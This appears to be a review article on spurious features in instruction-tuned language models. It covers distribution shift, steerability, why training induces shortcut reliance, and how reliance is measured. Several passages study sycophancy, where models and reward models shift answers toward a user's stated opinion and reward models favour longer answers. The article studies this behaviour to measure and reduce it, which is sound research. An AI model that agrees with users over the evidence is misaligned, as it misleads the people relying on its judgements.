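# Spurious features in instruction-tuned language models: robustness under distribution shift and steering toward unseen features

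## Core features, spurious features and the kinds of distribution shift

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a large body of text. After this stage alone, it often fails to do what a user asks, so developers train it further on pairs of instructions and desired responses, which is called instruction tuning. *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2025) represents each training example as an instruction I, an input x and a response y. Training lowers the average of −log p(y | I, x), which makes the desired response more probable given the instruction and the input. This objective does not specify which part of the input the model should use. If an incidental property of the texts is correlated with the right answers in training, a model can score well by relying on that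 property, and it will fail once the correlation no longer holds.

For example, in natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding, a model judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the label "neutral"). Given the premise "All three museums close on Mondays", the hypothesis "One of the museums opens every day" is a contradiction, while "The museums are free on Sundays" is neutral. The MNLI corpus contains such pairs from several genres of text. Lamb and colleagues sample from it so that genre correlates with the label to a degree they control, matching government documents with contradiction, fiction with neutral, and travel writing with entailment.

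### Predictivity and reliance

A core feature determines the correct answer both in training and after a shift in the data. Here it is the logical relation between premise and hypothesis. A spurious feature goes with certain answers in training but need not do so later, and genre is the spurious feature of the example. The strength of the link is its predictivity. For a genre s that goes with the label y_s,

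ρ(s) = P(Y = y_s | S = s),

the probability that a pair from genre s really has the label y_s. At a predictivity of 0.9, nine in ten government pairs are contradictions. At 1/3, with the other two labels equally common within each genre, genre carries no information about the label, and the data are balanced.

A feature's predictivity is a property of the dataset, so measuring it does not show whether a model relies on the feature. A counterfactual edit can test reliance, for example by rewriting a pair from a travel guide in the register of a government report while keeping the logical relation the same. If the model's answer changes, the model relies on genre. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes such comparisons as invariance tests, which check whether a prediction changes when a property that should not causally affect the label changes.

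A model can rely on a spurious feature even when changing that feature doesn't change its answer. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) study biographies of attorneys and paralegals in which gender is the spurious feature. They prove that, under their assumptions about how the texts arise, each gender adds a constant to the log-odds of the answer in a model that has learned its training distribution exactly. The constant is the logarithm of how much more common that gender is in one occupation than in the other. If 95% of the biographies in one occupation describe one gender and 95% in the other occupation describe the other, the constant is about 2.9 in either direction. When the rest of a biography makes both occupations equally likely, the model gives one of them a probability of 95% or 5%, depending on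 names and pronouns. When the rest of the biography alone would justify 99.9% for an occupation, the model still gives it 98% if the gender is the less common one there, so the answer stays the same and a count of changed answers would miss the effect of gender.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

A model that answers from genre alone, using the pairing given above, is right 90% of the time on a test set with a predictivity of 0.9 and 10% of the time on one with a predictivity of 0.1. A third test set pairs each genre with a different label, again at 0.9, so that government pairs, for example, are mostly neutral. The model's accuracy on this set is 5%, because the remaining tenth of the government pairs divides evenly between the two other labels, and the model gives only one of them. Lamb and colleagues build these three kinds of test set, which they call "high", "low" and "flipped",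 along with a balanced one.

The table compares this model with two others. All three are hypothetical. One uses only the logical relation and classifies it correctly 88% of the time, whatever the genre. The other uses genre on a random half of the examples and the logical relation on the rest, where it is also correct 88% of the time.

| Test set | Genre only | Logical relation only | Half and half |
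|---|---|---|---|
| Predictivity 0.9 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Balanced (1/3) | 33% | 88% | 61% |
| Predictivity 0.1 | 10% | 88% | 49% |
| Flipped, 0.9 | 5% | 88% | 46.5% |

In the first row, the three models have nearly the same accuracy, and the worst model is slightly ahead. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, corresponds to this row if the training data had a predictivity of 0.9. The models differ clearly only in how their accuracy changes down the columns. If a model follows genre on a share r of examples and has accuracy a on the rest, its overall accuracy is r·ρ + (1 − r)·a, so dividing the drop from the first row to the third by 0.8 gives r.

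This inference needs care because accuracy also varies for other reasons. The four test sets mix the same nine combinations of genre and label in different proportions. If a model is less accurate on contradictions in fiction than on other pairs, its accuracy will therefore vary a little across the sets even if it doesn't use genre as a cue. The problem grows when the test sets contain different kinds of text. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) tested whether models treat high word overlap between premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment. On high-overlap pairs without entailment, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% in one challenge set and 93.6% in MNLI. The challenge set also required understanding passive constructions and adverbs of probability, which are rare in MNLI, so part of the gap may be unrelated to overlap.

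### Correlation shift, value shift and rewording

All the changes in the table are correlation shifts, in which the genres stay the same but their link to the labels changes. In a value shift, the test data contain genres absent from training. Lamb and colleagues hold back three genres for this purpose, which the corpus labels face-to-face, nineeleven and verbatim. A model that answers from genre has not learned which label goes with each of these. It will still give a label, perhaps the one it learned for a similar genre. At a predictivity of 0.9, it will be right on 90% of a new genre if that label happens to fit and on 5% if it does not.

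Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put the distinction in formal terms for image classification, with "diversity shift" as their name for value shift. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution. For a feature with separate values, such as genre, their two measures become

D_div = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|, over values s that occur in only one of the two distributions,

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(s)·q(s)) · Σ_y |p(y | s) − q(y | s)|, over values s that occur in both.

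Both measures lie between 0 and 1. With three equally common genres and a predictivity of 0.9 in training, the correlation shift is 0.80 for a test set with a predictivity of 0.1 and 0.85 for the flipped set. These values equal the genre-only model's drops in accuracy, from 90% to 10% and from 90% to 5%. For the three held-back genres, the correlation shift is 0 because no genre occurs in both the training and test data, and the value shift is 1.

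Ye and colleagues tested a range of training methods on four image datasets with mainly value shift and three with mainly correlation shift. Most methods improved on ordinary training for no more than one of the two kinds of shift. The same may or may not hold for language models, but success under one kind of shift is weak evidence of success under the other.

Rewording the prompt is neither kind of shift. Lamb and colleagues also test their models on ten paraphrases of each type of instruction. The paraphrases leave the premise, hypothesis, genre and correct label unchanged, so both measures above are zero for genre. A model that fails on this test is sensitive to how instructions are phrased, which is a separate defect and not evidence that the model relies on genre.

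### Spurious for which task, and under which shifts

Genre is an easy case because one can change a text's register without changing its logic. Negation words are harder because they correlate with contradiction in inference datasets but also affect the correct answer. The correlation arises partly because the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses tended to produce contradictions by negating the premise. Joshi and colleagues distinguish a feature's probability of necessity, the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature, from its probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review is low on both, while "not" in a hypothesis is often necessary for contradiction but seldom sufficient. Invariance is therefore the right requirement for the director's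 name but the wrong one for "not", because removing "not" can change the correct answer. When Joshi and colleagues removed such necessary features from a model's internal representations, performance fell significantly. The model should instead interpret negation together with the rest of the sentence. Even then, as *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out, the frequency of negation varies between datasets, and a predictor that relies on negation being rare has not learned the task.

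Whether a demographic cue such as religion or gender is spurious also depends on the kind of question, even within a single set of questions. US law treats these cues as spurious in most hiring decisions, as people commonly do, but a synagogue looking for an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and introduces eight sets of 2,000 questions. Half of the questions call for a distinction between groups and half for equal treatment, so a model whose answers don't depend on group membership can at best get the second half right. Wang, Phan and colleagues found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks assumed that groups should always be treated the same. Four of their own eight sets rest on value judgements that they acknowledge users may dispute, so even the core feature is open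 to argument for those questions. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) treats equal treatment and attention to relevant differences as complementary aims.

Genre is likewise the core feature when the instruction asks which genre a text belongs to, and the logical relation then becomes the possible distraction. Lamb and colleagues built their training data so that genre carries no information about the true label and the logical relation carries none about the label that goes with the genre, which means a model cannot use one feature in place of the other.

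Whether a feature is spurious depends as much on the set of shifts under consideration as on the task. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12 framed spuriousness in causal terms, the usual sense in statistics. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to unseen data, but the papers rarely specified which data. Without that specification, every feature would be spurious, because for any correlation one can construct a distribution in which it breaks. The causal criterion does not settle the matter either, because a feature can be predictive without being a cause. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but one may well predict the other as long as the moon's orbit stays the same.

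Formal definitions differ on this point. Matton and colleagues allow only the link between spurious feature and label to change, and require every value of the feature to occur in training, so their definition includes correlation shift but excludes value shift. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if, once the core feature is known, it still carries information about the target in training but none in deployment. Applied strictly, this definition would not count genre as spurious, because the logical relation fixes the label and genre adds no further information, however predictive it is. The definition suits tasks in which the core feature leaves some doubt about the label. It can still cover the present example if we consider that a model reads the logical relation imperfectly, and that genre does add information to an imperfect reading.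 *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no unified formal definition, and defines a shortcut only relative to another feature. Lamb and colleagues' broader definition is sufficient for what follows, with the task and the shifts stated each time.

### Robustness and steerability

A model is robust if its accuracy holds when the link between spurious feature and label changes. It is steerable if an instruction or some other intervention can change which feature it answers from. A model can be robust without being steerable. Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on balanced data with the true labels and no mention of features. With an ordinary prompt it averaged 89.0% over the four test sets, with a standard deviation between sets of 0.9 percentage points, so it was robust. They then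 told it to answer from genre and counted how often it gave the label paired with the genre. The average was 33.4%. Random guessing would give a similar average, but it would score near 33% on every set, whereas a model that kept giving the true label would score anywhere from 5% to 90% depending on the set. The standard deviation between sets was 27.5 points, which fits a model that kept giving the true label. The test was a little unfair, because nothing in training had revealed which label went with which genre, but the model evidently kept answering from the logical relation despite the instruction.

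A model could also be steerable without being robust. For example, it might ignore genre when instructed to but rely on it whenever the prompt doesn't specify a feature.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as successful steering. Lamb and colleagues treat an instruction to use genre as changing the right answer to the label paired with that genre. In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) score every answer against the original label and ask whether the model reaches it using different evidence, although they do use labels derived from the spurious feature in training. Accuracy cannot show which evidence the model used, so they also examine how predictions change when they alter particular features.

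One can intervene in five places. A user can name the feature to use or ignore in the prompt. A developer can change the training data by balancing the labels within each genre, or by adding examples that teach the model to follow such instructions. One can also add a steering vector to the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. A steering vector is a direction that makes some behaviour more or less likely. One can alter the model's weights, as Chung and colleagues do by adding small updates for different kinds of evidence, which the instruction turns up or down. Finally, one can change the spurious feature in the input text before the model answers. Matton and colleagues produce a version of the text for each value of the feature and average the model's predictions over them.

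## Why training makes models rely on spurious features

A model can come to rely on a spurious feature without faulty training. When the rest of the text leaves some doubt about the answer, using a correlated feature lowers the training loss, so a model that fits the data perfectly will use it. Matton and colleagues use a small causal graph to derive the constant that such a model adds to its log-odds.

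### A perfect fit to the wrong distribution

In the graph, the label Y and the spurious feature S both affect the text, but Y does so only through the label-relevant content, X_Y. In the biographies of attorneys and paralegals, occupation (Y) determines which duties the text describes, and gender (S) determines the names and pronouns. Occupation and gender may be correlated, but gender has no effect on X_Y, so X_Y and gender are independent given occupation. This means that among attorneys, biographies of men and women describe the same duties equally often.

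Bayes' rule gives the odds of the label once content and spurious feature are both known:

P(Y=1 | X_Y, S) / P(Y=0 | X_Y, S) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] · [P(X_Y, S | Y=1) / P(X_Y, S | Y=0)].

Because of the independence, the last factor splits into a ratio for the content and a ratio for S. The prior odds multiplied by the content ratio are the odds that the content alone would justify. Taking logarithms,

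logit P(Y=1 | X_Y=x, S=s) = logit f*(x) + λ(s), with λ(s) = log [P(S=s | Y=1) / P(S=s | Y=0)],

where logit p is log(p / (1 − p)) and f*(x) is P(Y=1 | X_Y=x). Some predictors have the same average loss however the link between S and Y changes, and f* has the lowest loss among them. A model that has learned its training distribution exactly departs from this best invariant predictor by λ(s), whatever the content.

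Suppose the content of a text gives the positive label a probability of 0.3, and the text also contains a cue found in 90% of positive and 10% of negative training examples. Then λ is log 9, about 2.2, which raises the odds from 3:7 to 27:7 and the prediction to about 0.79. Without the cue, λ is −2.2 and the prediction is about 0.05. Both predictions match the label frequencies in the training data, so a model that ignored the cue would have a higher loss. If the association reverses at test time, only about 5% of texts with this content and the cue are positive, but the model still predicts 0.79 because it has correctly fitted the training distribution.

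The derivation also assumes that any content can occur with either label. When the content determines the label, its log-odds are infinite, so adding 2.2 changes nothing. In natural language inference, the logical relation does determine the label, so genre helps only a model that identifies the relation imperfectly. How much such a model relies on genre depends on how imperfectly it identifies the relation, which the formula does not account for.

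Matton and colleagues also tested this cause by varying the correlation in fine-tuning data. They trained six instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Each solution was followed by a sentence in which the user called it correct, called it incorrect or claimed to be unsure. The "incorrect" sentence followed a share p of the wrong solutions and 1 − p of the right ones, and the other two sentences split the rest equally. At p = 0.95, the "unsure" sentence therefore followed 47.5% of right solutions and 2.5% of wrong ones. Its λ is log 19, or about 2.9, in favour of "correct", although its wording doesn't suggest that the solution is correct.

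In one test, Matton and colleagues put the "unsure" sentence after every solution, half of which were correct. If a model used no information from the solution itself, the formula would give "correct" a probability of 95% every time, which is 45 percentage points too high on average. The table compares predictions calculated from the formula for this report with the measured calibration error, which is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and the share of solutions that are correct. The researchers trained one version of each model to predict every token of the training examples and another to predict only the answer.

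| p in training | λ of "unsure" | Predicted error | Measured, all tokens | Measured, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 25 | 28.0 | 22.6 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 45 | 44.7 | 45.1 |

The agreement is closer than one should expect, since the models did get some information from the solutions and had some calibration error even at p = 0.50. Still, the error grows with the correlation much as the formula implies. A constant shift should leave the ranking of solutions unchanged, and the ranking barely changed for the models trained on all tokens. Their AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen right solution above a randomly chosen wrong one, fell only from 0.71 at p = 0.50 to 0.70 at p = 0.95. For the models trained on answers alone, it fell from 0.78 to 0.67, which the formula does not predict. A strong cue seems to have made these models worse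 at judging the solutions themselves.

The clearest evidence that the training correlation causes the reliance is a comparison of models trained with and without it. On a test set where the user's opinion is unrelated to correctness, models trained on answers alone at p = 0.95 had an AUROC of 0.58, while the same models trained on balanced data had an AUROC of 0.79. For the biographies, with gender as the cue, the AUROCs were 0.79 and 0.95, respectively.

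Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal View of Instruction Tuning*, trace spurious correlations in instruction data to the way people collect datasets. In their causal graph, abstract properties of language generate both the text and the label. Only some of these properties matter for a given task, and each dataset has its own mix of them. Their example is a set of texts from pizza enthusiasts, in which food and positive sentiment occur together so often that a model may treat any mention of food as a sign of approval.

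Pooling datasets, as instruction tuning does, can create a correlation that none of them has on its own. If one dataset contains pizza reviews that are nearly all positive, and another contains telephone reviews that are nearly all negative, then food predicts sentiment in the pooled data but not within either dataset. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a learner can separate two properties only if some task in the mixture depends on one but not the other. A wider range of tasks can therefore help where more data for the same tasks would not.

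### Features that are easier to extract

The term λ(s) is the amount of reliance that the training statistics justify. Neural networks often rely on a feature more than this. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains the excess by the feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers set out to vary availability and predictivity independently, which is seldom possible with natural data.

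Each of their synthetic examples starts from two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature. Each number is normally distributed, with mean +μ in one class and −μ in the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that the sign of its number matches the class, which rises with μ. To make the input, the researchers multiply each number by a random direction in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplitude, then add the two results. A larger amplitude makes a feature more prominent without making it more informative. They then measure how closely the decisions of a trained network and of a statistically optimal classifier follow the spurious feature. The difference between the two measurements, which they call shortcut bias, lies between −1 and 1.

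When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the one with the larger amplitude. They could also rely more on a spurious feature than on a more predictive core feature if the spurious feature's amplitude was large enough. In one setting that produced a bias, the spurious feature had a predictivity of 0.85, compared with 0.9 for the core feature, but 64 times the amplitude. The bias grew with the number of layers. It was small in linear networks, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

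Hermann and colleagues show theoretically that a very wide two-layer network with nonlinear (ReLU) units is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's amplitude and μ increases with its predictivity. A core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 has a μ of about 1.28, and a spurious feature with a predictivity of 0.85 has a μ of about 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the spurious feature once its amplitude is more than 1.24 times the core feature's. A spurious feature with a predictivity of 0.7 needs about 2.4 times the amplitude. In a linear network, amplitude makes no difference to this comparison. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

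The same thing happens with photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell land birds from water birds, with the background as the spurious feature. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. They then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour, and accuracy on these images rose. The changes did not alter how predictive the background was, so the improvement shows that availability itself affects how much the classifier relies on a feature.

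It is harder to separate the two properties when measuring availability in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of availability was higher when the spurious feature correlated more strongly with the label. When the data contained several spurious features, the measure could also miss one that the network learned later than another.

None of this work used language models. It is plausible that the findings extend to them, because the user's opinion in the mathematics task appears in plain words at the end of the input, whereas checking a solution takes several steps of reasoning. The fall in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.67 fits this explanation. But Matton and colleagues varied only how predictive the opinion was. To show that availability was responsible, one would also have to vary how easy the opinion is to extract while keeping its predictivity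 constant.

### What models learn from instructions

Instruction tuning may also reward a model for learning the form of an answer without learning how the instruction determines it. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tested whether tuned models use the content of their instructions at all by training them on altered instructions. They trained a 770-million-parameter version of the language model T5 on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 unseen tasks, each with a definition and worked examples. In one experiment, they cut the definition of each classification task down to its list of permitted labels and deleted the definitions of tasks that call for free text. In another, they replaced the worked example with one that had the right format but a wrong answer.

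Neither change hurt performance much. On unseen tasks, tuning raised the score for overlap with reference answers from 22 to about 46, and models trained on damaged instructions got most or all of this gain. Models trained on correct examples scored slightly higher only at 200 training examples per task. Results were similar for the larger LLaMA-7B, which got 59.2% exact matches on classification with the full definitions and 56.6% with the reduced ones, compared with 4.4% before tuning.

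Kung and Peng then tested how much of the gain came from learning the answer format alone. A program that guessed at random among the permitted labels scored 42.6%. The untuned T5 scored about 13%, mainly because only 27% of its answers were permitted labels. After tuning on one example per task, 97% of its answers were permitted labels and it scored 43%, no better than guessing. With 200 examples per task it scored 52%, so it had learned something beyond the format.

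These experiments intervene on training data, but they support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title may suggest. In the experiment on definitions, each model was tested with the same kind of definition it was trained on. The result shows that most of the gain doesn't require full definitions, but it doesn't show whether a model trained with them would ignore them. Kung and Peng found some evidence that it would not. When they removed the definitions for Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Wrong examples at test time also lowered every model's score, including the scores of models trained on wrong examples.

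Later work offers a different reason why damaged instructions did so little harm. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, 2024) found that models trained on responses alone still followed instructions. Even models trained only on a narrow domain such as poetry wrote recipes when asked. This suggests that pre-training already teaches a model which responses go with which instructions, a possibility Kung and Peng had listed among their study's limitations. If so, tuning on damaged instructions can bring out the ability to follow instructions, even if such tuning could not teach that ability.

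The usual training objective doesn't directly train models to model the instruction either, since it counts errors only on the response. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three instruction datasets, training each combination with 35 weightings of prompt and response tokens, for 525 models in all. The usual weighting was never the best on average over five benchmarks. The best weighting beat it by 6.55% on average, but this overstates the advantage because the researchers used the same benchmarks to select it. In many cases, training on prompts alone improved instruction following over the pre-trained model, which agrees with Hewitt. A moderate weight on the response also made models less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Chatterjee and colleagues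 suspect that full weight on the response encourages models to memorise common response patterns.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found such patterns in the responses of tuned models. They left the instructions intact and compared each model's token probabilities before and after tuning. Full tuning, which updates all the weights, shifted probabilities throughout the response, while LoRA, which adds only small low-rank updates to the weights, shifted them mainly at the start of each sentence. Human experts traced 87% of 1,000 false or useless phrases from fully tuned models to training examples about a similar concept, compared with 13.9% of 500 such phrases from LoRA-tuned models. Asked about the longest and shortest English words, one model borrowed from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest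 atom.

Here, a superficial resemblance between questions appears to cue particular words in the answer. Ghosh and colleagues call these links causal, but they base this on experts' judgements of resemblance. Establishing a link by intervention would require removing the suspected training example and retraining the model.

A model may also follow most instructions well but fail when an instruction conflicts with the usual answer to a task, because in ordinary training data, following the instruction seldom means giving a different answer from the usual one. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which instruction-tuned models failed to follow simple instructions to modify their answers. Models that were better at mathematics did not necessarily follow instructions better, since they could solve the problem and still miss the requested constraint. An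 instruction to answer based on genre instead of the logical relation creates the same kind of conflict.

### Length, formatting and agreement in preference training

Developers commonly follow instruction tuning with training on preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choice. The language model then learns to produce answers with a high reward. In the usual formulation, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a rater chooses answer a over answer b is

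P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The difference between two answers' scores is thus the log-odds that raters choose one over the other, so anything that makes raters more likely to choose an answer raises its score. Suppose raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 70% of the time. Greater length then adds log(7/3), or about 0.85, to the score. Suppose also that raters prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one of the same length 65% of the time, so correctness adds about 0.62. Raters would then choose the correct answer over a longer incorrect one only 44% of the time.

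A reward model can learn to use length as a cue because longer answers are better on average, perhaps because they leave less out. Length is then a spurious feature like genre. Raters may also prefer the longer of two equally good answers. In that case the reward model predicts their choices correctly, and the mistake is treating those choices as a measure of quality. The model can learn to favour headings and bullet points for either reason, as well as agreement with the user if raters tend to choose answers that share their opinions. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would correct neither problem.

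Training against the reward model then causes a distribution shift of its own. Length may have correlated somewhat with quality in the answers that raters compared. But a language model that can raise its reward by adding sentences will produce long answers of any quality, so length becomes a less reliable indicator of quality than it was in the reward model's training data.

The evidence that reward models use length is mostly behavioural. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which preference models, even with 175 billion parameters, often ranked an incorrect answer above a correct one when the incorrect answer was longer. Such a finding shows that the models rely on length, but not which training data caused them to.

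Ghosh and colleagues did intervene on length, but in instruction tuning rather than preference training. They had GPT-4 shorten the responses in a set of 1,000 training examples known for long, detailed responses. A model tuned on the original set tended to prolong its answers with invented details when it lacked the knowledge. The model tuned on the shortened set did so less and scored higher for factual accuracy and helpfulness, though its answers had somewhat less depth. The length of training responses thus affects how much a model invents, but the experiment does not show how raters come to reward length.

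Some of reward models' preferences may come from pre-training rather than from correlations in the preference data. Clymer and colleagues trained LLaMA models to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them under 69 distribution shifts. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python programming instructions was right 84% of the time on questions about US history. But models trained on ordinary pairs of instructions and responses often chose wrongly when the prompt mentioned a reward, such as $100 or a free personal trainer, for answering incorrectly. The researchers found that reward models typically preferred responses to which the pre-trained model assigned a high probability. Such responses resemble what a person might write on the internet, and a person might well answer incorrectly to get the reward. On this account, fine-tuning fails to remove the preference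 because in ordinary examples the probable response is usually also the one that follows the instruction. Even the methods that generalised better than standard fine-tuning stayed near or below chance on 6 of the 15 hardest shifts.

The most recent controlled figures are for the bias toward agreeing with the user. Matton and colleagues ran their mathematics test on the same six models before doing any fine-tuning of their own. The AUROC was 0.62 when the user gave no opinion, 0.95 when the user's opinion was usually right, 0.55 when it was unrelated to correctness, and 0.11 when the user called 95% of the correct solutions incorrect. The solutions were the same throughout, so the differences come from the sentences that added the user's opinion.

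Fine-tuning on data in which the opinion was strongly predictive, again at p = 0.95, lowered the AUROC on the reversed test only a little further, to between 0.06 and 0.08. The models had evidently relied heavily on the opinion from the start. Training on balanced data raised the AUROC to 0.79 when the models learned to predict only the answer. Fine-tuning data can therefore remove much of the agreement bias, but these results don't identify its cause. The bias may come from raters who reward agreement. It may also come from pre-training, since what people write about a solution is often true, and treating a user's opinion as evidence is reasonable when the prompt doesn't warn against it. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to train otherwise identical models on preference data that differs only in how often the preferred answer agrees with the user.

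## How reliance is measured, and what tests of instruction-tuned models find

Researchers test for reliance on a spurious feature in three ways. They can change only the feature and count how many answers change, keep the feature but destroy the meaning of the input, or compare accuracy across test sets in which the feature predicts the correct answer to different degrees.

### Changing only the spurious feature

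The options in a multiple-choice question are easy to reorder without changing the content. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), the small open model Phi-3-mini correctly chose option A, "heat", when asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. When the researchers moved "heat" to B, C and D in turn, the model still chose A, which then stood for "electrical", "solar" and "light". Only the order differed between the four prompts, so the order caused the errors.

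Counting such changes across a whole test set is less conclusive, partly because many models choose their words with some randomness and may change an answer even when the prompt stays the same. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test to eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Shuffling the options changed whether the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was right on 30% of the questions. But the model lost 150 right answers and gained 158, and it showed no significant preference for any letter. When Ku asked it the same questions five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them. Much of the 30% is therefore probably noise, and counts of changed answers need to be compared with those from repeated runs of the unchanged prompt.

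The count also depends on how firmly the model held its answer in the first place. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two influences in tests where the prompt includes a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Let a be the model's own answer and x the suggested one, with probabilities p₀ before the suggestion and p₁ after it. Then

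gap = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x),

push = gap − [log p₁(a) − log p₁(x)].

The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the gap. For example, if a model gives its own answer 50% and the suggested one 30%, the gap is 0.5, and a suggestion with a push of 2 makes the suggested answer more likely than the model's own. If the model gives them 95% and 2%, the gap is 3.9, and it keeps its answer even though the same push influenced it just as much. Because any added sentence may shift the probabilities, Yao and colleagues use a sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it as a baseline.

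Matton and colleagues measure reliance similarly, by averaging the difference in a model's log-odds between two edits of the same text. Under their assumptions, this difference is λ(s) − λ(s′), whatever the content of the text. Like the push, this measure requires access to the model's probabilities.

### Destroying the meaning

Another test removes or scrambles the part of the input that determines the answer. If the model still does better than chance, something in the rest of the input must be enough to produce the right answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applies this test to legal benchmarks by showing models the options without the question. A model that favours one position would do well whenever the right answer was there, so the researchers put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn for 400 questions. For all three models, average accuracy was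 within 0.022 of accuracy in the original order, so a preference for one position did not explain how well they did without the question. Shuffling the options would not fix such a benchmark, because the content of the options gives the answer away.

A test of this kind shows that a feature is enough to produce the answer, but not that the model uses that feature when the meaning is intact. The model may normally read the question and rely on the options alone only when it has no other information. It may also have memorised the item.

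### Comparing accuracy across test sets

Comparing accuracy across test sets in which a spurious feature predicts the label to different degrees shows how much relying on that feature lowers accuracy. Matton and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models before fine-tuning them. When the user's opinion was usually wrong, the models did far worse than chance at judging mathematics solutions. Gender had a much smaller effect on the same models. On biographies of attorneys and paralegals in which the link between gender and occupation was the reverse of that in the fine-tuning data, their AUROC was 0.762, and removing references to gender raised it only to 0.785.

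As with Joshi and colleagues' test of word overlap, the sets may differ in more than the intended feature. Editing each text avoids this problem if the edit changes only that feature.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) combine elements of all three tests to find out whether models associate grammatical patterns with subject areas. They describe a sentence by its syntactic template, which is its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun. Sentences with the same template can have many different meanings, so the template should not determine the answer.

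Their training data consist of pairs, such as Paris and France, from a database of facts derived from Wikipedia. The pairs cover places, people, organisations and creative works, with several types of relation in each area. Each type of relation, such as country or genre, has its own template. For countries, the model has to complete the sentence that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" by supplying "France". The researchers kept the wording neutral so that no single word would reveal the relation. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 Instruct, an open instruction-tuned model, on 21,606 of these examples.

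They tested the models on five variants of each prompt. The exact variant uses the wording from training. The synonym variant replaces words with similar ones ("broadly accepted to have a significant connection to"), and the antonym variant replaces them with opposites. The disfluent variant fills the same template with random words ("operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under"). The paraphrase variant keeps the meaning but does not use the template. Each variant appears once with the pair's own template and once with a template from another subject area, such as a genre template with a city and its country. The table gives the accuracy in these two conditions, in that order.

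| Variant | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the exact wording, a template from another area cut accuracy roughly in half at every model size. Accuracy fell by 0.41 to 0.54 in the instruction-tuned models, compared with 0.45 to 0.57 in versions of OLMo-2 that had not been instruction-tuned before the experiment. Larger models lost less accuracy on paraphrases in the pair's own area. Changing the sentence pattern while keeping the meaning lowered accuracy by 0.40 for the 1B model and 0.10 for the 13B model.

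The models did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, which suggests that the sentence's meaning had little effect on their performance. The antonyms are an imperfect test, however, because the one for countries has the subject "lack a superficial detachment" with the country, which could well describe a connection.

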